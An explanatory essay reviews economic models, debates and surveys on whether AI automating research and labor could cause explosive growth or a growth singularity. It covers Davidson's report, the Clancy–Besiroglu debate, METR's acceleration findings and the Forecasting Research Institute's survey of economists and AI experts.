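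where *k* is another constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *k* · *A*^(λ + φ − 1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises. If the sum is below 1, growth slows down even though machines do all the research, because discoveries get harder faster than the researchers multiply.

Write *r* for λ + φ and let *A* start at 1. For any *r* other than 1, the solution is

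*A*(*t*) = [1 − (*r* − 1)*kt*]^(−1/(*r* − 1))

If *r* is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and *A* becomes infinite at *t* = 1/((*r* − 1)*k*), the date of the finite-time singularity. With *r* = 2 and *k* = 0.02, this happens in year 50, as in the earlier example of infinite output. The date depends heavily on how far *r* exceeds 1. The table assumes that *k* is 0.5, a pace that would double *A* every 17 months if it never changed.

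| λ | φ | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | takes 15% longer | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | takes the same time | never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | takes 7% less time | after 20 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | takes 19% less time | after 7 years |

Nobody knows φ to within 0.1, so a forecaster who trusts this model completely could still be very unsure whether a singularity is coming. But the forecaster can use history to estimate whether the condition holds. λ + φ exceeds 1 exactly when λ/(1 − φ) does, and this ratio is the growth rate of ideas divided by the growth rate of research effort. The loop can sustain itself if each past doubling of research effort has more than doubled *A*.

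The equation also leaves out some physical limits. Ord points out that someone has to train and test each new system before it can improve the next. There can be no singularity unless the time this takes shrinks rapidly toward zero. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to treating λ as a constant, which assumes that going from one billion researchers to two billion helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. Ord also notes an omission that could make the model underestimate growth. Because *A* here measures how efficiently AI runs, the model describes more and more researchers of the same ability and ignores any gain from making them cleverer.

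### From ideas to output

A growth singularity requires the loop to include the production of goods. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume that AI can replace human labor. They write output as *A* · *K*^β, where *K* is the stock of machines, including those that do human work. The economy invests part of its output in more machines and part in research. Growth then accelerates if λ/(1 − φ) + β is greater than 1.

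For the US economy, they take λ/(1 − φ) to be about 0.32 from the work of Bloom and colleagues. Ideas alone would be much too weak to sustain the loop, so more machines also have to contribute. If β is 1, doubling the number of machines doubles output, since one could build a copy of every factory along with the robots that run it. Doubling research effort as well eventually raises *A* by a factor of 2^0.32, or 1.25. Output is then 2.5 times as high, which is enough for more than another doubling of both. The condition holds for any β above 0.68.

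Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy explains the history of growth through a feedback loop between output and population. Until about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. After that, families in rich countries had fewer children as incomes rose, and growth stopped accelerating. The loop remains broken today because machines need people, and a richer economy does not produce more people. AI workers would restore it, because a richer economy could build more of them. David Roodman's model, fitted to output since 10,000 BCE, gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of 30% growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson does not take these dates at face value, since such models imply that world growth should already be about 7%. Correcting for this delays the prediction by about 40 years.

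Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth would not require new ideas once AI could do people's jobs. They estimate that running software equivalent to a human brain would take about $15,000 worth of computing power. If each such system were as productive as an average American worker, an economy that saved more than a fifth of its output would grow by over 30% a year just by buying more of them. The calculation ignores wear and tear on the machines and assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency.

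The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that results like these follow almost trivially from assuming that the economy can accumulate every input. Each expansion of a pizzeria may pay for a larger one, but people eventually tire of pizza, so increasing returns in one business need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. The essay also expects the value of 0.32 to fall toward zero as AI researchers multiply. That decline alone would not stop the loop if β were 1 or more, so the essay's objection to β is more damaging. The 0.32 could also be too low. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that Fort and coauthors studied four decades of company data and found that firms were getting, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research.

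### Tasks that hold back the rest

The models above assume that machines can replace people more or less completely. In the earlier example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over only cognitive work, and the remaining physical tasks determine how fast the economy grows. Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links".

Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI learns to do five hours of it a hundred times faster, in three minutes, at almost no cost. The same workforce can then make almost twice as much. Making the AI a million times faster would add practically nothing, because people would still spend five hours on the rest.

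This example assumes that the product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. In practice, plenty of cheap work can partly make up for a shortage of the expensive kind, as when cheap design and simulation save some hours of building. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions and higher when substitution is easier. When half the tasks become free and σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers stay where they are, or 2^(1/(1 − σ)) if everyone moves to the tasks that still need people.

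| Elasticity σ | Output if workers stay (before = 1) | Output if workers move (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 8 |

Two economists can therefore accept the same model and disagree about its importance. Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* and calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half the economy's tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that with a standard elasticity of 2/3, it would rise fourfold. In the formula that assumes workers stay in their current tasks, a 50% gain corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37.

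Every entry in the table is finite, so partial automation cannot raise growth forever, but it could raise growth a great deal for a while. A fourfold rise in output is growth of 15% a year if it takes ten years, but less than 3% a year if it takes fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu count such temporary surges among their main arguments for explosive growth. So even with weak links, the probability of a year above the threshold depends largely on how quickly automation spreads.

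### Davidson's estimate and his reviewers

Davidson's report derives a probability from these arguments in two steps. It assigns a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI will be developed in time for explosive growth this century, and more than a third that explosive growth will occur if such AI is developed. Multiplying the two gives a probability of more than 10% that world growth will exceed 30% a year by 2100. This is a lower bound, so quoting it as Davidson's estimate understates his view, which an appendix gives as about 30%.

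The result depends heavily on the first step, the probability of human-level AI by 2080. Davidson cites estimates of about 15% and about 70%, and a survey of AI practitioners that gave about 30% or 60% depending on how the question was framed. With the second step fixed at one third, the result ranges from 5% to 23%. He bases the second step on more than growth models. Growth has accelerated before, and he argues that someone who doesn't know why should not rule out its happening again. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, but admits he spent very little time on that question.

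Benjamin Jones declined to give a number but considered 30% growth "very unlikely". He first disputed Davidson's argument that growth had risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so could rise tenfold again. Jones answered that the ratio depends on a poorly known starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same logic growth of 300% would be plausible. He thought history reliably shows an increase of about 3 percentage points. Davidson granted some of this, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss growth of 3%.

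Jones also asked what people would be buying. At 30% annual growth, income per person would be roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years. For comparison, American incomes today are about a hundred times the minimum needed for survival. Self-driving cars remove the driver, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. To make travel a thousand times more productive, someone would have to invent and build a new kind of transport while the owners of the old kind lobbied against it. Research has bottlenecks too. If an AI's theories could only be tested with a larger particle collider, physicists would have to wait for one to be built.

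Davidson's best reply was that much could happen without new infrastructure. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, and some people already spent more than $1 million. Giving everyone that standard of living would raise output a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year. Jones thought this changed the subject from advancing the frontier to helping poor countries catch up, which corruption and conflict often prevent. But he allowed that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, would be more plausible than sustained 30% growth, which narrowed their disagreement. Some of his objections do not apply to a definition that requires only one year of such growth.

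Higher productivity might also fail to raise output. If people can produce 30% more per hour and respond by working 23% fewer hours, output stays the same. This matters less as machines do more of the work, but output would still rise only if people wanted what the machines could make. Korinek raised a related question in his review, discussed above, about whose consumption GDP should count.

### Clancy against Besiroglu

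In the spring of 2023, Besiroglu debated Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, in Asterisk magazine. Both assumed AI that can perform most or all of the tasks people now do, and they argued over whether growth would then reach the debate's threshold of 20% a year for ten years. Besiroglu thought this 65% likely. Clancy said 10% to 20%, depending on his mood, and put most of that probability on the low end of explosive growth.

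Clancy's main evidence was that growth stayed at about 2% over the past century even as machines took over a great deal of human work. He explained this with a version of the model by Aghion and colleagues. Suppose that every task in invention is essential, and that each needs 1% more hours every year because discoveries get harder. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they replace can supply the extra hours that the remaining tasks need, and growth does not change. Explosive growth would require automation to go much faster or to cover every task.

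Besiroglu agreed, and expected AI to do both. Earlier machines replaced small pieces of a production process, and firms had to reorganize around each one at great expense. AI that can do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once. Investors can also buy more computing power much faster than a country can raise more engineers. He expected the world to go from having enough computing power to automate the first 20% of tasks to having enough for 90% within a few decades.

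He did not think AI had to automate every task, because output might rise by one or two orders of magnitude even if AI could never do a quarter of them. The formula in the previous part gives similar figures. If three quarters of tasks become free and everyone moves to the rest, output rises 16-fold with an elasticity of 1/2 and 64-fold with 2/3. A 16-fold rise over ten years is growth of 32% a year. Over fifty years it is less than 6% a year, so Clancy could accept the 16-fold rise and still be right if automation took long enough.

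Clancy expected this because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, and new drugs have to go through clinical trials. An AI may have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the necessary data. Audiences pay to see live performers although recordings are cheaper. In advertising and politics, rivals might use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts. He did not think any one of these could prevent explosive growth, but together they might slow automation enough to do so. Industries without bottlenecks would advance quickly, become cheap, and make up a shrinking share of GDP.

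Besiroglu answered several of these. Engineers could launch dozens of different rockets at once instead of one a year, which would waste rockets but save time. Better simulations could replace some experiments. The potential profits would pressure governments to relax their rules. A scarce material could stop growth only if it was vital, nothing could replace it, and even a huge effort could not increase the supply tenfold.

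Clancy found these replies speculative. Some were also circular, since they assumed that AI was already powerful enough to change politics. He distrusted forecasts that applied growth models so far outside the conditions they were built for. He also argued that if reasoning alone cannot tell us what a transformed economy would look like, a machine that is very good at reasoning may not transform the economy so quickly.

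The historical argument seems the weaker part of Clancy's case. In the past, displaced workers could always move to work that machines could not do, but the AI in this debate could do most of that work too. The long list of delays is harder to rebut, because a decade of growth at 20% leaves little time for slow sectors to catch up. Besiroglu concluded that, given such AI, any probability between 25% and 75% struck a reasonable balance, a range that includes his own figure but not Clancy's.

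### Multiplying the links

Besiroglu also thought it about 80% likely that AI would match people in both generality and ability this century. Multiplying this by his 65% gives 0.80 × 0.65 = 52%. A few months later, Erdil and Besiroglu gave almost the same estimate, putting the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by 2100 at about even. Their figure covers both events, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of explosive growth once AI can replace labor, or multiplied again by the chance of such AI. With the same 80%, Clancy's figures would give 8% to 16%.

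The 52% only approximates the probability of explosive growth by 2100. If the AI arrived in 2095, a decade of rapid growth could not finish by 2100. The product also leaves out explosive growth without such AI, for instance from very fast automation of three quarters of all tasks. If such growth had a 5% chance in the 20% of cases where the AI doesn't arrive, it would add one percentage point.

Probabilities can be multiplied even if the events aren't independent, as long as each figure is the probability of its event given all the earlier ones. Besiroglu's 65% meets this requirement because the debate assumed the AI from the start. Errors come from multiplying figures that people estimated separately. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance and cheap, capable robots a 40% chance, and multiplies them to get 20%. Human-level AI could help to design the robots, so their chance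 given such AI might be 70%, and the chance of getting both would then be 35%.

The error from assuming independence grows with the length of the chain. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of happening have an 11% chance of all happening if they are independent, but an 80% chance if a single cause decides them all. The assumption also matters for Clancy's list of bottlenecks. A hundred independent bottlenecks, each with a 1% chance of stopping explosive growth, would have a 63% chance of stopping it. The risk would be lower if one advance in AI could clear most of them. Clancy's remark about the power of reasoning suggests such a common cause, since if intelligence can achieve a lot, AI would probably both arrive sooner and do more for growth.

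Leaving out a link has the opposite effect, because it treats an uncertain step as certain. If someone arrived at 65% by assuming that governments would let AI do most jobs, and there is a 75% chance that they will, the 52% falls to 39%. If the 65% already allowed for the chance that they won't, multiplying by 75% would count the same obstacle twice. Definitions can also lead to double counting. Davidson cites a draft report in which his colleague Ajeya Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%, but she defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year. Multiplying that 80% by a further probability of explosive growth would count the growth twice.

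### New evidence on the strength of the loop

The 2021 and 2023 estimates relied mostly on theory and the history of other technologies. Researchers have since tried to measure the loop in AI itself. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. By the test described earlier, this means the loop could sustain itself on a fixed number of chips once AI did all the research.

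A more recent estimate is just above the dividing line. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, where anything above 2 is enough. This corresponds to a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Other published central estimates he lists range from 0.83, for computer chess, to 1.89, for language models. Tadepalli adds that the share of research tasks only people can do must also shrink fast enough, because efficient AI is of limited use if many tasks still need people. He estimates that this second condition is probably met.

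When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The percentage reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs, and his model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for training and experiments holds research back. The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. No intelligence explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while one occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

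The rest of the economy may strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose discoveries help each other. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect of these links outweighs diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, the condition on which Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed. The six years start once software research is fully automated, so dating the singularity also requires an estimate of when that happens.

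Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, reached a much less explosive result. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he stressed the need for better data. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise argue that AI research has diminishing returns, with each further gain requiring more resources than the last. Naam and the modelers differ partly over λ. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviewed experiments in which many AI agents work on a problem together. The agents solved more problems in a given time, but adding more agents soon did little to help with harder problems. If AI research depends mostly on solving hard problems, then λ is low and a model that counts every copy as another useful researcher is too optimistic.

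The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, and that it gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up.

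Employees reported that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls little weight. An employee who writes code 12 times faster may still wait as long for an experiment to finish, which is the problem of weak links again. METR also noted that its index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the doubling could be an overestimate. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions skeptics who think the progress is driven by spending on computing power, which has grown even faster than the models' abilities.

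Still, the doubling surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling shows that AI already contributes a lot to its own development, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the loop barely works.

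It does not show that the loop can sustain itself. If λ is 0.5, AI help equivalent to four times the research effort would double the pace of progress whether *r* was 0.8 or 1.2. If *r* was 0.8, the gain would fade unless the company kept adding chips and staff, while at 1.2 it would keep growing even without them. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to observe the pace of progress when chips and staff stop growing, and no leading AI company has stopped adding either.

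The METR findings affect estimates of explosive growth in output mainly through the probability of human-level AI. They make Besiroglu's 80% for human-level AI this century look cautious. Raising it to 95% would lift his 52% for explosive growth to 62%, but Clancy's 8–16% would rise only to 10–19%, because he had assumed human-level AI from the start and his doubts were about clinical trials, building permits and everything else that would come after it.

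## What economists forecast when asked for numbers

Besiroglu's 65% and Clancy's 10% to 20% are the estimates of two researchers. Learning what economists in general expect requires surveying many of them, and most pollsters have asked for opinions rather than numbers.

The Kent Clark Center asks a panel of leading American economists whether they agree with a claim and how confident they are. One claim was that AI would bring a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over ten years. Darrell Duffie of Stanford agreed despite his uncertainty. Iván Werning of MIT expected a positive effect but thought it debatable whether it would be substantial. Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, replied that substantial growth would require applications that did not exist yet and that complex organizations would take time to adopt. Chad Syverson of Chicago expected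 substantial gains, though he thought the statistics would probably understate them at first and overstate them later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the panel agrees that AI will raise productivity but is uncertain by how much.

Such answers don't give a probability of explosive growth, because an economist who expected growth to rise from 2% to 3% could agree with the claim, and so could one who expected it to reach 30%. A *Financial Times* poll of 94 economists from October 2026 has the same limitation. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that 54% of them expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. The 54% is a share of economists, so the poll could have shown 100% if all 94 had thought such gains only slightly more likely than not.

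### Who took part in the large survey

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for numerical forecasts in a study led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the institute. They collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

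Participants took eight hours on average to answer. The institute paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour, the superforecasters $60 an hour, and members of the public a flat $30 or $40. It also offered prizes of up to $500 for the best written explanations. No payment depended on the accuracy of the forecasts, which nobody will be able to judge for years.

Even at that rate of pay, only 147 of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted (3%) finished. It later excluded some who did not meet its criteria. By contrast, 38 of the 54 superforecasters it approached took part. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those invited, and only two belonged to the group of famous economists the institute had hoped to include.

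To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to economists from underrepresented regions and levels of experience. This lowered one of the main results, the economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s assuming rapid AI progress, from 4.0% to 3.5%. The weights can only account for characteristics that the researchers measured. If economists who find the subject silly tended to ignore the invitation, the weights would not correct for their absence.

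The researchers did not reweight the AI experts, and readers disagree about whether that group's forecasts are biased up or down. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the superforecasters who took part, says the institute listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, before removing duplicates, and got answers from 30. The blogger wonders whether the employees who expected the least impact from AI were the ones willing to take a day off from building it. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, suspects the opposite bias, that AI experts forecast higher growth partly out of self-interest ("talking your own book"). That could apply to the 27 who work for AI companies, but less obviously to the 25 who study AI policy. Both biases are plausible, and nobody has measured either.

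### The scenarios and the questions

To separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects, the researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that would take a person up to five days, autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Research that used to take years takes days, weeks or months. AI agents manage companies as well as highly competent chief executives, and robots can clean and do repairs in any home in the world.

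The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. They don't specify whether anyone uses AI for this work, since laws or habits might slow adoption.

Participants had to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and give the probability that the panel would most often choose each scenario as the best match. Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a post that a linguist wrote with the help of AI, calls this "mental gymnastics", especially for members of the public. The answer depends on both how much progress occurs and how the experts judge it, so someone who was 90% sure of rapid progress but expected the experts to be hard to impress should have answered with less than 90%. The linguist also considered all three scenarios too rosy, and thought that PhD-level literature reviews by 2030 would count as moderate progress.

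The main question about economic growth was how fast US real GDP would grow per year, on average, in 2025–2029 and in 2045–2049. Participants first gave an unconditional forecast and then one for each scenario. For the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, they gave a low value, a median and a high value, which they thought growth had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. Someone who answers 1%, 3.5% and 7% gives growth an 80% chance of being between 1% and 7%.

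The researchers then checked the forecasts for contradictions. An expert who forecast 2%, 3% and 4% growth in the three scenarios could not consistently forecast 5% overall, because one of the three has to happen. They asked experts with such answers to reconsider and dropped the answers that remained contradictory. They also asked about any median growth forecast above 30%, in case it was a typo. These checks made the results slightly more conservative.

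The first period covers 2025–2029, but the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030. Growth forecasts for the first period are therefore for the years leading up to powerful AI, and we can learn almost nothing from them about its effects, so the later period is more useful here.

### What they forecast

The probabilities in the table are group averages, and the growth figures are medians. The last row gives the range from the median low value to the median high value.

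| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rapid scenario | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth 2025–2029, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth 2045–2049, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
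| 80% range for 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability and the moderate one 47%, so they thought it 61% likely that AI would advance at least moderately. Yet their unconditional forecast is for growth close to the recent US rate. Even if machines surpass people at most tasks by the end of 2030, the median economist expects slower growth in the late 2040s than the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973.

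These forecasts are still higher than most official ones. Of nine forecasts for the late 2020s from government agencies, banks and others, eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, is above the economists' 2.5%. The two for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. Because small differences in growth compound, the economists' figures imply that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid AI progress than in their unconditional forecast. The economy has grown by about that much since 2016. The economists also expect rapid progress to reduce the share of adults who work or look for work from 62% to 55%, so output per worker would grow faster than total output.

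No group's median forecast comes near explosive growth. The high forecasts come from a minority, which is largest among the AI experts. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts put growth in the late 2040s at 10% or more, while the top quarter of economists put it at 4.5% or more.

The answers are now at least nine months old, and opinions about AI were already shifting as the survey ended. In a separate panel that the institute questioned in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario 20% instead of 10%, although growth forecasts were much the same. (The 14% in the table is an average, which a few high answers pull above the median.)

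### Why so much AI would bring so little growth

The economists' most common explanation was that faster growth would take time to arrive. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity because firms had to reorganize their work around them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the economists also mentioned the years needed to build power plants, data centers and robot factories. Others expected an aging population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

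One economist who forecast just 1.5% for 2025–2029 argued instead that many uses of chatbots add nothing to GDP because they involve no payment, and that the measured value of a service such as medical diagnosis may fall where AI makes it cheaper. The economist also argued that if the owners of AI receive most of the gains, ordinary households may lack the income to buy what it can produce.

Thinking Aides, written by a linguist, objects that some of this reasoning is muddled. The study lists an aging population and a shortage of chips together as reasons for modest growth, but an aging population would offset the gains from AI, whereas a chip shortage would prevent them. The difference matters for long-range forecasts because a chip shortage in 2028 explains little about the economy of 2048, while an aging population might still hold back growth then, unless robots can do the work of the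 missing people.

The people with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to transform science enough to outweigh all the obstacles. One economist thought AI would eventually reach the level of the rapid scenario even if it hadn't by 2030, but that natural resources, politics and how much people can consume would limit sustainable growth to around 20% a year. Other participants doubted that US GDP would mean much in such a world. They were unsure whether it would include production in outer space, or whether the United States would still exist.

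The superforecaster who blogs as Bayesian Investor was among the most optimistic. The blogger no longer had the answers to this survey, but in answers to similar questions from February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and forecast median growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a low value of 11% and a high value of 85%. The reasoning resembles Davidson's, that AI able to do human work has the same effect as very fast population growth. The blogger found no sign that other participants had considered this, and suspected that they relied too much on the past. The researchers admit that this is possible, since the page where people entered their forecasts prominently displayed a chart of past growth.

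The chart cannot explain everything, because some economists have argued at length for similar conclusions without it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Moll is the same Benjamin Moll who is betting against MacAskill. Their baseline is higher than the median economist's forecast for the rapid scenario but still far from explosive. They also note that AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth, so the gap between the two professions is real even if the survey did not capture all of it.

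### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, a skeptic who came to expect the rapid scenario would also expect much faster growth, but the Forecasting Research Institute found the opposite.

The researchers measured disagreement by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of how widely numbers are spread. Imagine drawing one of the scenarios at random, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible in that scenario. Repeated draws would give many different growth rates, and the variance has four sources. For the economists' forecasts of 2045–2049, the shares are:

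| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth within the same scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI contributes more than fifty times as much to the spread of forecasts as disagreement about its progress. But most of the spread comes from the typical economist being very unsure what will happen in any given scenario.

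The 0.3% is so low mainly because economists, on average, expect rapid AI progress to raise growth by only about one percentage point. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less and another quarter gave it 20% or more, but moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they expected rapid progress to raise growth by 20 points, the same disagreement would change the forecast by 2.7 points.

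The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability below 17% and another quarter gave it one above 60%, but the 0.3% does not include this disagreement about AI. Any effect it has on the growth forecasts counts as disagreement about economics. The researchers mention a related problem, that two people can read the same scenario and imagine different machines. They believe the effect is small, because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios in much the same way.

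Cunningham was also trying to explain a different gap, between people who expect ordinary growth and people who expect an explosion. Few respondents expect an explosion, and the researchers acknowledge that the survey may not include the most extreme views in the industry. Their result describes disagreement among economists who mostly expect growth of 2% to 5%.

Other evidence supports their conclusion, however. Besiroglu and Clancy assumed the same AI and still gave very different probabilities. Moll and Imas do not expect double-digit growth, even though they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already under way.

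The two kinds of disagreement are sometimes hard to tell apart. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known 2024 papers, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula to predict how much AI will raise productivity. Acemoglu gets about 0.07 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel get 0.5 to 1.3, because their inputs differ. One input is the share of tasks that AI can do profitably, which depends on both how good the AI is and what it costs firms to use it. Bayesian Investor adds that AI could change the speed of its own adoption. If AI can run a new company almost without human employees, adoption need not wait for old companies to reorganize.

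### What the survey implies about growth above 10% or 15%

The researchers never asked for the probability of explosive growth. The closest figure is the high value, the rate that each economist thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding. For the rapid scenario, the typical economist put it at 7%. That implies a chance between zero and 10% that growth exceeds 15%, and the three answers don't narrow the range further.

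To fill the gap, the researchers assumed that each person's beliefs followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. This makes variances easy to calculate, but a normal curve gives very little probability to values far from its center. The economists' typical answers for the rapid scenario were 1%, 3.5% and 7%. A normal curve is symmetric, so it cannot fit all three exactly. One centered at 3.5% with an 80% range six percentage points wide has a standard deviation of 2.34 points. On that curve, growth of 15% is 4.9 standard deviations above the center, and the chance of exceeding it is less than one in a million.

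Other curves do pass exactly through all three values, and they give very different results.

| Curve | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance of growth above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.3% | 1 in 2 million |
| Lognormal, shifted | 1.7% | 1 in 1,400 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.8% | 1 in 160 |
| Cauchy | 5.5% | 1 in 32 |

(The lognormal treats growth plus 5.25 points as the quantity with a skewed distribution. The last two curves have a different width on each side of the median.)

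An economist could give those three answers and hold any of these beliefs. The probability of 15% growth varies by a factor of about 70,000 depending on the curve, which the researchers chose for other reasons. A fat-tailed curve seems closer to how people think about AI. Someone who expects 3.5% growth probably also sees a small chance that they have misunderstood the whole subject, but the survey can't measure that chance.

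The institute averaged each group's fitted curves and published the resulting probability of growth above 10%. The table below shows its figures for 2045–2049, with a simple check in the last column.

| Group | Above 10%, rapid scenario | Above 10%, unconditional | Minimum implied by the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| AI experts | 10.4% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 5.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
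| Public | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The economists' 5.0% is much higher than the 0.3% from the single normal curve because the average includes people whose forecasts are well above the typical one. It would be a mistake to quote the middle column as the probability of a growth singularity, or even of something close to it, because its figures are inconsistent with those in the last column. AI experts give the rapid scenario a 16.1% chance, and under the fitted curves, growth above 10% has a 10.4% chance in that scenario. The unconditional probability must therefore be at least the product of the two, 1.7%, since the other scenarios can only add to it, but the published figure is 1.4%. The superforecasters' and the public's figures are inconsistent in the same way. Much of the inconsistency probably arises because the normal curves cut off the upper end of the unconditional forecasts.

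The researchers also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. The instructions told people to enter −100% if human economic activity had ceased, and some gave that as their low value because they feared a catastrophe. One economist who did so also gave a best case of 20% growth. A normal curve fitted to that economist's answers of −100%, 4% and 20% would put more than a third of the probability above 20%, where the economist had put only a tenth.

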